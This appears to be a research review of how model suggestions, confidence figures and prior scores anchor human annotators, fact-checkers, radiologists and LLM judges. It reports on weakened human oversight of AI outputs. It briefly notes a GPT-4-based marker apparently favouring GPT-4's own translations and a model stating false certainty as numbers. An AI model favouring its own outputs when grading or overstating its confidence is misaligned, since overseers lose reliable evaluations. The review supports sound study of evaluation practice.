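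In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the inflation was much larger than in this example. They scored the models by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For the label "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", GPT-4's score rose from 0.28, too low to be useful for most purposes, to 0.82. For "Discussion of post-pandemic future", it was 0.81 against both groups' labels. Scores rose most on the labels where the model and unaided people had disagreed most, which is also where they had the most room to rise.

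Inflation can also change which of two models looks better. Berzak and colleagues tested this with parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. Their annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and five months of practice. For each of 360 sentences by learners of English, one student analysed the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two other students each reviewed the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis.

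This gave three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows the share of words that each parser linked to the correct word with the correct type of link, according to each key.

| Parser being scored | Key made from a person's analysis | Key made from its own output | Key made from the other parser's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 87.9% | 84.9% |

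The parsers are practically tied on the first key. Each parser leads by 3.5 to 4.3 points on a key made from its own output, so a researcher who used Turbo for pre-annotation would conclude that Turbo was clearly the better program. The other parser also gains, since the two programs make many of the same choices.

Berzak and colleagues also checked the quality of the keys, which Schroeder and colleagues could not do. Wherever the keys differed, the fifth student ranked the options without knowing their source. The student preferred the key that began with a person's work in 57 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. This share was 74 to 85 percent where a reviewer had approved a choice that only one of the parsers had made, but 52 to 58 percent, close to chance, where both parsers had made the choice. Reviewers who seem anchored on the parsers' shared choices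 may therefore sometimes be accepting an equally good analysis.

The first key was also influenced, because its reviewers had seen an analysis proposed by another person. They left about 95 percent of it unchanged. This is a problem for any study that treats human labels as a neutral baseline when one person has checked another's work.

### Experts, warnings and the work of correcting

Crowdworkers might be unusually easy to influence, since they are new to the material and have little at stake. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied how suggestions affect specialists. Four experts in international policy analysed interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two of them listed topics without suggestions and ended with a joint list of 27. The other two first saw 22 topics from GPT-4 and ended with 12, mostly by merging or deleting its suggestions instead of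 adding their own.

With two people on each side, individual habits could explain that gap. But all four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, and GPT-4 had missed five of them. One was policing and surveillance. It took up a small part of the interviews, but the experts firmly defended it. Annotators can reject a bad suggestion by looking at it, but they have to do the analysis themselves to notice a missing one. The same difficulty affected the mammogram readers who found fewer cancers where the AI had marked nothing.

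In the second stage, each expert used the agreed topics to label one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggested labels visible. Average chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 was 43.9 percent without suggestions and 71.5 percent with them, and it was higher with suggestions for every expert and every interview. GPT-4's precision, the share of its labels that the experts also gave, rose from 44.0 to 71.4 percent. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also worked faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words per minute compared with 96 without them. These speeds exclude one expert because of interruptions.

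Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, repeated the design with six analysts and school improvement plans from Missouri. They added a condition in which the analysts saw the model's suggestions along with a warning to be sceptical of them because of anchoring. Agreement with the model was 54.6 percent without suggestions, 73.4 percent with them, and 71.4 percent with suggestions and the warning. The warning did not remove the effect, and with only six analysts, the two-point drop may be due to chance.

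Akter and colleagues found no significant difference between conditions in how often the analysts used any of the 13 topics. The suggestions could still have anchored the analysts, who might assign "attendance" to the same number of paragraphs in both conditions but choose different paragraphs, which would change their agreement with the model. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a shift of ten percentage points for the more common topics. Still, a researcher who only wants to know the main topics in the plans might lose little by using the suggestions.

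Solving the earlier formula for r gives a rough way to compare these studies. It converts each rise in agreement into the share of the original disagreement that disappeared once people saw the model's labels.

| Study | Annotators | Agreement with the model, unaided | With suggestions | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Majority of five crowdworkers | 40% | 81–87% | 68–78% |
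| Choi and colleagues | Policy experts | 43.9% | 71.5% | 49% |
| Akter and colleagues | Analysts of school plans | 54.6% | 73.4% | 41% |
| Akter and colleagues | The same analysts, warned | 54.6% | 71.4% | 37% |
| Berzak and colleagues, Turbo | Students trained in grammar | 82.3% | 89.2% | 39% |
| Berzak and colleagues, RBG | Students trained in grammar | 82.1% | 87.9% | 32% |

The studies measure agreement differently, and the crowdworkers' figure is high partly because it counts majority votes, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful. But even people with relevant knowledge or long training gave up a third to a half of their disagreements with the model. Expertise seems to reduce the model's influence but leave much of it.

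The design of the form also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some wrong. Half the participants only had to say whether each figure was correct, while the others also had to enter the right value for any figure they rejected.

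Participants who had to type accepted more wrong figures, as the researchers had expected, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, but the difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for who the participants were. So the extra work made people more accepting without making them less accurate. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the suggestions are wrong, which was four times out of seven in this test. A grading form on which raters must write a reason whenever they depart from the proposed score would add similar work, and presumably also make them more accepting.

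Two other changes had no clear effect. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, though the bonus was small. People who first saw three wrong figures checked the later ones in much the same way as people who first saw three right ones. This casts some doubt on the idea that radiologists followed wrong suggestions because the first ten had been right, though three figures is a short run.

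Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance. Among those who had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier, the more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. In the Greek marking experiment, teachers who on average disliked the idea of AI grading still deferred to a harsh AI mark. These findings are compatible because a sceptical group can still go along with a suggestion even if its most sceptical members do so less. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so it may also be that careful people are both more sceptical and better at reading tables.

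### Whether disagreement disappears

For some tasks no single label is right, and researchers want to record the spread of answers. If reasonable people disagree about whether a comment is hateful, a dataset in which all the annotators agree has lost that disagreement, and a reward model trained on it would learn a consensus that people don't have.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025) looked for this loss in a pilot study with 18 volunteers. The volunteers watched 30 video clips, mostly ambiguous surveillance footage, marked where each event began and ended, and labelled it as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer worked on five clips from scratch and five that a model had already divided and labelled. The model's suggestions cut the average time by 23 percent, from 190 seconds to 146.

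Volunteers who saw the suggestions agreed with each other more, but mainly about timing. The spread in their end times for events fell by over 40 percent. Their labels stayed almost as varied. Entropy, which is higher when answers are more varied, went from 1.18 to 1.17 for event labels and from 0.64 to 0.60 for the choice between normal and abnormal. Closer agreement on timing is no great loss if people still differ over what they saw. As Gutiérrez and colleagues point out, the pilot is too small to rule out a modest loss of variety.

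The record of edits is also mixed. The volunteers accepted only 24 percent of the model's segments unchanged and relabelled half of them, but they never deleted one. They may have found every segment worth keeping in some form, or they may have reworked the model's division of the clip without considering whether each event belonged there. Counting edits would make the volunteers look independent in either case.

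### Where annotators corrected the model

Two studies give a more favourable picture of how people handle suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) gave tweets about pandemic rules to 21 social science students whose only training was a set of guidelines. The students labelled each tweet as unrelated to the rules, neutral, supportive or critical. One group worked without suggestions, a second saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and a third saw suggestions from a model that also learned from each student's own answers.

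Students who worked alone matched the experts on 71 percent of a set of test tweets, compared with 91 percent for the second group and 83 percent for the third. The gains are large, but the suggestions on those tweets were right 97 and 94 percent of the time. The test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model, which reached only 68 percent on expert tweets held back from its training. The comparison therefore shows that people gain from suggestions that are nearly always right, but not how they handle wrong ones. Students in the second group would have scored 97 percent by accepting every suggestion, so their changes added more errors than they fixed.

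The ordinary tweets are more informative. The students accepted roughly 70 percent of all suggestions, with no increase in the second round to suggest growing trust. Many of their corrections look sensible. The model tended to label any mention of "measures" as a comment on government policy, even in a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit, and students in the second group alone changed 99 such labels from neutral to unrelated. However, nobody knows how many wrong labels the students accepted, because these tweets had no expert labels. The researchers also removed one student who had accepted almost everything in under a second per tweet, which is reasonable for cleaning a dataset but excludes the clearest case of over-reliance from the results.

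*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) studied a task closer to grading. Professional translators judged translations from English into German by marking each error and then giving a score from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a system built on GPT-4 had already marked the likely errors. The translators could change those marks but still chose the score themselves.

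Assistance cut the time per marked error from 71 seconds to 31. The time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52, because assisted translators ended up with over three times as many errors. Assistance therefore saves a lot of time for a team that wants a detailed list of errors, but little for a team that only wants scores.

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether the translators were just accepting the system's marks by planting errors that the system left unmarked, such as a sentence ending in the words "squirrels are never". Assisted translators marked 71 percent of these errors, compared with 56 percent for unassisted translators, but they scored the damaged translation below the original less often, in 76 percent of cases compared with 86 percent. Assisted translators accepted 84 percent of the system's marks directly before such a passage and 73 percent directly after it. The researchers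 concluded from these results and the steady rate of edits throughout the task that automation bias was low.

The conclusion holds for glaring mistakes, but the comparison with unassisted translators is less reassuring. Translators working alone marked 0.45 errors per passage. The system proposed 1.51, and assisted translators finished with 1.63. Either translators miss most errors when they work alone, or they accept many proposed marks for things they would not have called errors. The average score also fell with assistance, from 81.8 to 76.7, although the system proposed no scores.

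There is some evidence that the translators learned from the marks as well as being anchored by them. Their scores matched an independent expert evaluation of the same translations somewhat better with the marks than without them. Two translators who scored the same passage also agreed more when they saw the marks, but misleading marks would increase agreement too.

### What might protect annotators

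These results differ from the earlier ones partly because the studies used different measures. The German study counted how often people changed a suggestion, whereas the studies in the table compared people who saw suggestions with people who did not. If a model is wrong on half of the items and annotators correct 30 percent of its labels, all of them wrong ones, the annotators will look critical even though a fifth of the finished labels are still the model's mistakes. A high correction rate is therefore good evidence that annotators don't accept suggestions blindly, but only weak evidence that the suggestions don't anchor them.

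Annotators seem to catch more of a model's errors when the errors are easy to check. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants caught 82 percent of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 percent when spotting the error required applying a rule about which emissions count. The study had no group without suggestions, so some of that gap reflects how hard the rule was. The gap still fits the other results, since it is obvious that a protective suit isn't government policy and that "squirrels are never" isn't a translation, but much less obvious whether a remark about a clinic expresses "trust" or "support".

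Written rules alone do not prevent anchoring. The grammar annotators had detailed guidelines and months of practice, yet they still accepted the parser's answer in about a third of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. To find a parser's mistake, they had to redo the analysis, which is the work pre-annotation is meant to save. Anchoring probably depends on how much more effort it takes to check a suggestion than to accept it, and a proposed quality score for an essay is about as hard to check as anything an annotator sees.

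Showing translators marked errors may therefore be better than showing them a proposed score. A mark directs the translator to particular words, and the translator can read them and disagree. A proposed score of 75 doesn't indicate what to look at. The drop of five points shows that marks still move the final score, and an absence of marks could also mislead. When the system found no errors in a passage, translators added none in 88 percent of cases, either because the passage was good or because they had stopped looking. Zouhar and colleagues did not test a proposed score, so the advantage of marks is only a reasonable guess. A study could test it by showing some graders a model's score for a translation and others the errors behind that score, with both kinds of suggestion wrong equally often.

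The translation study also includes the closest example in this research to a model assessing its own work. GPT-4 was one of the translation systems under review, and the system that marked errors for the human graders was also built on GPT-4. GPT-4 came first both in the assisted ranking and when the marking system ranked the translations by itself. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign of favouritism and suggest using a different model to mark the errors. GPT-4's translations may have been the best, but if a model misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, graders who rely on its marks are likely to miss them too.

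## Human raters who see a model's stated confidence

The annotators in those projects saw a model's labels but not how confident the model was in them. A confidence figure could help annotators decide where to put their effort. They might accept the labels marked 95 percent and check the ones marked 60. But a figure could also make a label look more authoritative, so that annotators defer to it more. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared displays with and without such a figure in a series of experiments at Google DeepMind.

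### An AI fact-checker and its confidence

The raters judged whether individual sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The majority view of three trained fact-checkers was treated as the correct answer for each sentence.

An AI checker assessed the same sentences. It split each one into claims, searched the web, chose quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs in the wrong format. The most common verdict became the final one, and its share of the usable runs became the confidence figure. If 30 of 40 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 75 percent. These figures matched the checker's real accuracy fairly well.

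A different model wrote the text that the raters graded. The checker's confidence was a self-assessment of its own verdict, but the verdict and the confidence were both outside assessments of the sentence. The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and was related to the model that wrote the text, so it may have been prone to some of the same errors.

Across all the sentences, the checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and individual raters, hired online, were right 75.1 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the checker was right 60.5 percent of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. A confidence figure should be most useful on these sentences, because a low figure gives raters a good reason to trust their own research over the checker's verdict.

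The main experiments used ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output, along with warnings that it could be misleading. When the display included confidence, raters saw a label such as "low (65%)" and were told they could read the percentage as the chance that the verdict was right.

On the 280 sentences, unaided raters were right 67.3 percent of the time. (A figure caption gives 69.3 percent, but the lower number fits the paper's other results.) Raters who saw only the search results and the chosen evidence were right 73.3 percent of the time, and no other display produced a significant improvement. The table splits the results by whether the checker's verdict was right. Figures marked "about" are estimates that apply the paper's regression coefficients to the unaided rate.

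| What raters saw | Correct when the checker was right | Correct when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 43% |
| The same, with reasoning, a verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% |

Raters who saw everything gained about 13 points when the checker was right and lost about 15 when it was wrong. Because the checker was right on about 60 percent of these sentences, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Raters still clearly over-relied on the checker when it was wrong, even though the screen showed that its confidence was low.

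It is less clear that the confidence figure caused any of the harm. Adding it to the evidence, reasoning and verdict moved raters two or three points closer to their unaided accuracy in both columns, well within the margin of error. In another group, raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence figure were right about 53 percent of the time when the checker was wrong, significantly less often than unaided raters. Raters who saw only the verdict were not significantly worse than unaided raters, but the paper's coefficients put their accuracy between 53 and 57 percent, so the confidence figure may have made almost no difference. The experiment does show that a low confidence figure did not protect raters from a wrong verdict.

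Only the evidence-only display helped raters when the checker was right without hurting them when it was wrong. This fits the earlier guess that translators would do better with marked errors than with a proposed score, since marked errors and quoted evidence both give the grader something to check instead of a conclusion. Raters may also have reached a better answer from the same quotations, since a checker can draw the wrong verdict from sound evidence. A display with arguments for both verdicts side by side also avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help raters when the checker was right.

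The over-reliance result is better supported than the benefit of showing evidence alone. That benefit had a p-value of 0.023, which could be due to chance because the study compared nine displays with one unaided group. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a bonus for accuracy, raters with evidence scored 72.4 percent and unaided raters scored 68.9 percent, no longer a significant difference. Raters still over-relied on the reasoning and verdict, even though they could double their hourly pay by getting 80 percent of their answers right.

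In a later wave, raters from the same pool had become better at the task and judged 74.1 percent of the 280 sentences correctly without help. Evidence alone no longer helped them, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0 percent. Raters should rely less on an unchanged checker as their own judgment improves, and these raters apparently did not adjust enough. The same display without the confidence figure caused a smaller drop that was not significant. This hints that the figure itself did harm, but the earlier wave showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, and raters in the later wave could take part in more than one group.

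### The follow-up on other tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up to the DeepMind study, with the same first author and a wider range of questions. Its 1,886 items came from nine sources and included science questions, long stories and tests of whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. On the questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, raters saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

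Their accuracy rose from 28.4 percent to 38.3 percent. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues describe this gap as overreliance. But wrong suggestions did not make these raters less accurate than they were unaided, and even a sensible rater would gain more from right suggestions than from wrong ones.

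The display may also have reduced the effect of the model's mistakes, because its second answer was sometimes right when its first was wrong. But when the researchers read individual cases, they found that some participants had apparently anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was correct. This would be worth testing by randomising the order of the two answers.

Raters in this study saw answers and explanations but no confidence figure, so the study offers little evidence about how such a figure would affect them. For some tasks, the figure would have been useless. The researchers collected GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

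### Fact-checkers who overrode a confident AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave AI too little weight. The economists paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that each statement was true. Participants could look things up and saw the right answer after each judgment. GPT-4o had not written the statements, so its probabilities were again not self-assessments.

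When the AI gave a statement less than a 33 percent or more than a 69 percent chance of being true, participants would have been more accurate if they had followed it. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true. Someone who has found a reliable page that contradicts the statement is right to override the AI, but the overall results show that participants did so too often.

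A second experiment, with 2,000 people, included some statements without a probability and others with one of three rounded probabilities. This lets readers compare people's accuracy with and without a stated probability.

| Average AI probability that the statements were true | Correct without seeing it | Correct after seeing it | Correct if they had followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 61% | 73% | 76% |
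| 57% | 64% | about 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 74% | 78% | 81% |

Seeing the AI's stated probability improved people's judgments where the AI had useful information and did not change them where it did not. People still scored about three points lower than they could have by following the more confident predictions. Exact probabilities worked no better than the rounded ones. Overall accuracy was 72.3 percent with exact probabilities, 72.5 percent with rounded ones, and 68.9 percent with none.

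These participants handled the AI's uncertainty better than the DeepMind raters did, possibly because they saw it in a different form. "Accurate, low confidence" still favors one answer, and the DeepMind raters who did worst also saw an argument for that answer. A bare 57 percent gives people almost no reason to favor either answer, particularly when they know that 65 percent of all the statements are true. Immediate feedback may also have taught participants how much to trust the number. Neither study tested these explanations.

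The researchers attribute most of the under-reliance to participants' overconfidence. Participants responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should have, but they gave their own information too much weight. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29 percent were true. They also checked less carefully when the AI was sure, spending about 40 percent less time on statements it gave a probability of 100 percent than on those it gave 50 percent. The researchers estimate that this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

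GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, and overriding an AI does more harm as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best possible combination of people and AI would be negligibly more accurate on this task than the AI alone.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight and were still misled

Radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight, though the result is more complicated than the one for fact-checkers. Agarwal and colleagues showed 227 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability for each of several conditions. Judged against five specialists' assessments, the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average.

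The average obscures both gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but they did worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. They could see from the probability that the AI was unsure, just as the DeepMind raters could from the word "low", but this did not prevent the harm in either case.

People can give a model's predictions too little weight overall and still be misled by some of them. Suppose a rater and a model disagree on 100 true-or-false questions, and the model is right on 80. If the rater can't tell which 80, their best strategy is to accept the model's answer every time. If they instead accept it on a random half, they will on average correct 40 of their own mistakes and change 10 right answers to wrong ones. They have trusted the model too little, but researchers who looked only at the model's mistakes would still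 find over-reliance.

The choice of items matters for the same reason. The DeepMind comparison covers sentences on which the checker was unsure and less accurate than the raters, so even modest trust in it could be too much. The fact-checkers lost accuracy mainly where the AI was sure and usually right. Someone who trusts a model about equally whatever its confidence could make both mistakes, trusting it too much when it is unsure and too little when it is sure.

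The radiologists also made an error that is harder to notice. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers estimated how radiologists combined the two using odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Their best-fitting formula is roughly

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26

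The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. In an ideal combination, both exponents would be 1, and the ratio would include only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The exponent of 0.26 means radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight.

Suppose 20 percent of patients have a condition, which gives odds of 1/4. For one patient, the AI gives a probability of 40 percent, or odds of 2/3, so its likelihood ratio is (2/3)/(1/4), or about 2.67. The radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow on the X-ray and thinks the probability is 50 percent, which gives odds of 1. The formula gives final odds of 2.67^0.26, or about 1.29, which is a probability of 56 percent.

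The radiologist's new estimate is higher than both their original 50 percent and the AI's 40 percent. If the AI based its prediction on the same shadow, it added no new evidence of disease, and the radiologist should have stayed at 50 percent. Giving the AI little weight only reduced the error from counting the shadow twice, which at full weight would have raised the estimate to 73 percent.

The data show the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, seeing it raised radiologists' estimates on average, whereas the ideal combination would have lowered them. The formula fitted better than two alternatives that allowed for the overlap, although the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis. Fewer than half of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI, so the average weight hides large differences between them.

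Double counting is a particular risk with self-assessments, because a model can be confident in the same fluent mistakes that seem right to a rater. Telling raters how often the model is right would not fix this, because they would also need to know how often the model is wrong on the answers that seem right to them.

### Confidence from the model that wrote the answer

The confidence figures in these experiments were more trustworthy than many that a rater would see in practice. DeepMind's came from repeated runs of the checker, and the fact-checking researchers had corrected GPT-4o's probabilities against known answers. A number that a model writes next to its answer can be much less informative. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it had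 to answer in words, but in 80 percent when it had to give a number. It tended to choose 5, the value for "certain", whatever the situation. If raters trust such a number, it will only make them more lenient.

Words may therefore be the better way for some models to express confidence, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people also use them better. But readers have to interpret them. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) collects phrases that models use to express doubt in seven languages and has people give each phrase a range of probabilities, not a single value. If one reader takes "I think" to mean 60 percent and another 85, a model can't be well calibrated for both.

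The effect of confident wording also differs between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with the beginning of a model's response, and measured how often they relied on it. The study estimated the risk that people would rely on a wrong answer by multiplying how often they relied on confident phrases by how often the models were overconfident. The risk was highest in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times the English figure.

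This is direct evidence about self-assessment, because the phrases express a model's confidence in its own answer. But the researchers chose hard questions to encourage reliance on the model, and a rater who can look up the answer should depend less on the model's tone. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that readers trust a confident wrong answer as often as a confident right one. That is reasonable when they know nothing about the subject, but not when they can spot some of the errors.

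*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment that is closer to grading. A Helper gives instructions for placing a piece, and a Worker carries them out and replies. The 210 participants read the conversation and judged whether the Worker's latest move was correct. Different groups saw different kinds of reply.

| Worker's reply | How confident it seemed (0–100) | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
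|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Described | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Self-hedged | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Participants who saw generic replies accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. Those who saw hedged replies rejected far more of the wrong moves and only slightly more of the correct ones. They distinguished the two about as well as participants who could see the puzzle board. The detail in the hedged replies probably explains some of the improvement, because described replies also helped without seeming any less confident.

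The researchers also tested self-hedged replies as an exploratory addition. These seemed about as unsure as the hedged replies but were much less useful. Participants became more suspicious of every move, including the correct ones. If the hedges came from the Worker itself, as the name suggests, they did not match its mistakes closely enough to guide a reader. That would also explain why sounding less confident was not enough.

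The Worker placed only 36 percent of the pieces correctly in this experiment's puzzles. At that rate, participants would judge about 67 percent of moves correctly with the hedged replies, but only 54 percent with the self-hedged ones. If they rejected every move without reading the replies, they would judge 64 percent correctly.

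## Language-model judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use an LLM judge in place of human raters. The judge's prompt contains the answer and the grading instructions, and the surrounding software sometimes adds a score that the answer, or an earlier draft of it, has already received. This is a proposed score rather than a self-assessment, because it comes from an earlier evaluation and not from the answer's author. Researchers have measured how such scores affect judges, but mostly with low scores, whereas a model's grade for its own work is likely to be high.

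### How the score reaches the judge

Revision loops are an obvious way for an earlier score to reach a judge. One model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and an answer below the pass mark goes back for another attempt. If the software includes a log of earlier attempts in the next prompt, the judge sees a line such as "Prior score: 2.7" next to the new draft. Similarly, when one model sorts items and another checks the result, the second can see the labels the first assigned.

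Some developers deliberately include a score in the judge's prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes prompts that include a different answer and its score, to give the judge a fixed point on the scale and make its grading more consistent.

A judge's own first score can also influence its later ones when it scores several criteria in one reply, because a language model generates each part of a reply based on the text before it. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores of the same kind of summary.

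A correlation that high doesn't prove carry-over, since GPT-4 may have formed one overall impression of each summary and reported it four times. Stureborg and colleagues came closer to testing this by changing the order in which GPT-3.5 scored the criteria. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when it scored coherence first and 0.368 when it scored coherence last. This suggests a little carry-over, though both models are now obsolete.

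### Eight judges and a low prior score

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the revision loop directly. They used 20 texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote the texts to be competent but not exceptional. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

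The judges worked under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained no metadata. In the second, it included a note that the text was a revision. In the third, it included the note, an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99. The text was the same in all three. The researchers used four settings for the randomness of the judge's output and repeated each combination 100 times, for a total of 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

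The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

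Seven of the eight judges gave significantly lower scores, though the drop was barely significant for Gemma and the largest Llama. The acceptance changes for the last two judges in the table could be due to chance. Size does not predict resistance here, because the smallest Llama moved far more than the other two.

The number of calls makes these averages precise for the 20 texts, but 20 texts are a small sample of what judges grade. Claude's score fell by 0.71 on average, with an uncertainty range of 0.25 to 1.14 from the choice of texts. Among the 60 combinations of judge and text with an ordinary score between 3 and 4.5, the score fell in 50, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23. This suggests the scores didn't fall only because good texts have more room to move down than up.

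In a revision loop, one rejection can make the next more likely, even if the first was bad luck, so a good draft can keep being sent back. Suppose a judge accepts 60 percent of drafts without metadata and 38 percent with it, a drop about as large as Claude's. If every draft is equally good, an answer that fails once needs an average of 1.7 more attempts without the metadata and 2.6 with it.

The effect was weakest for code review, where scores fell by 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. This may be because a claim about code is easier to check than the quality of a story. Annotators also deferred less on errors that were easy to check. But this result comes from five texts, and it varied more between judges than the results for the other tasks.

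It is harder to say whether the judges made a mistake. The prompt presented the scores as genuine evaluations, and a judge that trusts an earlier evaluator should give that evaluator's score some weight. But the prompt also described the text as a revision, so the low score presumably belonged to a worse draft. When human peer reviewers scored a flawed paper and then saw the corrected version, their first score had no detectable influence on their second.

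### Whether the size of the number matters

Classic anchoring depends on the value of the number, as it did with the wheel of fortune. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the same was true of GPT-4.1, for which users can see the probability of each possible next piece of text. They chose a creative-writing text on which the metadata had a strong effect and looked at the first digit of the score.

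Without metadata, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a 92.6 percent probability and the digit 4 a 7.4 percent probability. With the full metadata, it gave the digit 4 a probability of nearly 100 percent. Raising the prior score from 1.0 to 2.0, 3.0 and then 3.9 changed almost nothing.

This looks more like a reaction to rejection than like anchoring. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so a 1.0 and a 3.9 both meant that an earlier evaluator had rejected the text. A judge could react to that and ignore the number.

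However, the first digit is a coarse measure. The average score with the metadata was 4.36, so GPT-4.1 was using decimals, which could have varied with the prior score while the first digit stayed at 4. The probability of a 4 also could not rise once it had reached 100 percent.

GPT-4.1 did follow the prior score on another text, a summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues used to test remedies. The judge's score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score. This anchoring index is not far below the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune. A linear fit puts the judge's score at about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.2 after a prior score of 3.9. The latter is almost the same as the 4.25 that GPT-4.1 gave without metadata, so the mere presence of a prior score seems to have had little effect on this text.

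When GPT-4.1 saw four prior scores for the summary, which averaged 2.48, its own score fell from 4.25 to 3.82, or 24 percent of the distance to that average. This weight is not extreme. By the formula for the best weight on advice, it would be right if the earlier evaluator's typical error were about 1.8 times the judge's own and their errors were independent. The judge misjudged the quality of the prior scores, which were random, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

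Tests on three Llama models don't settle the question. The smallest model showed a weaker version of GPT-4.1's pattern on the creative-writing text. The other two barely reacted to the metadata, so their results don't show how the size of the number affects judges that do react.

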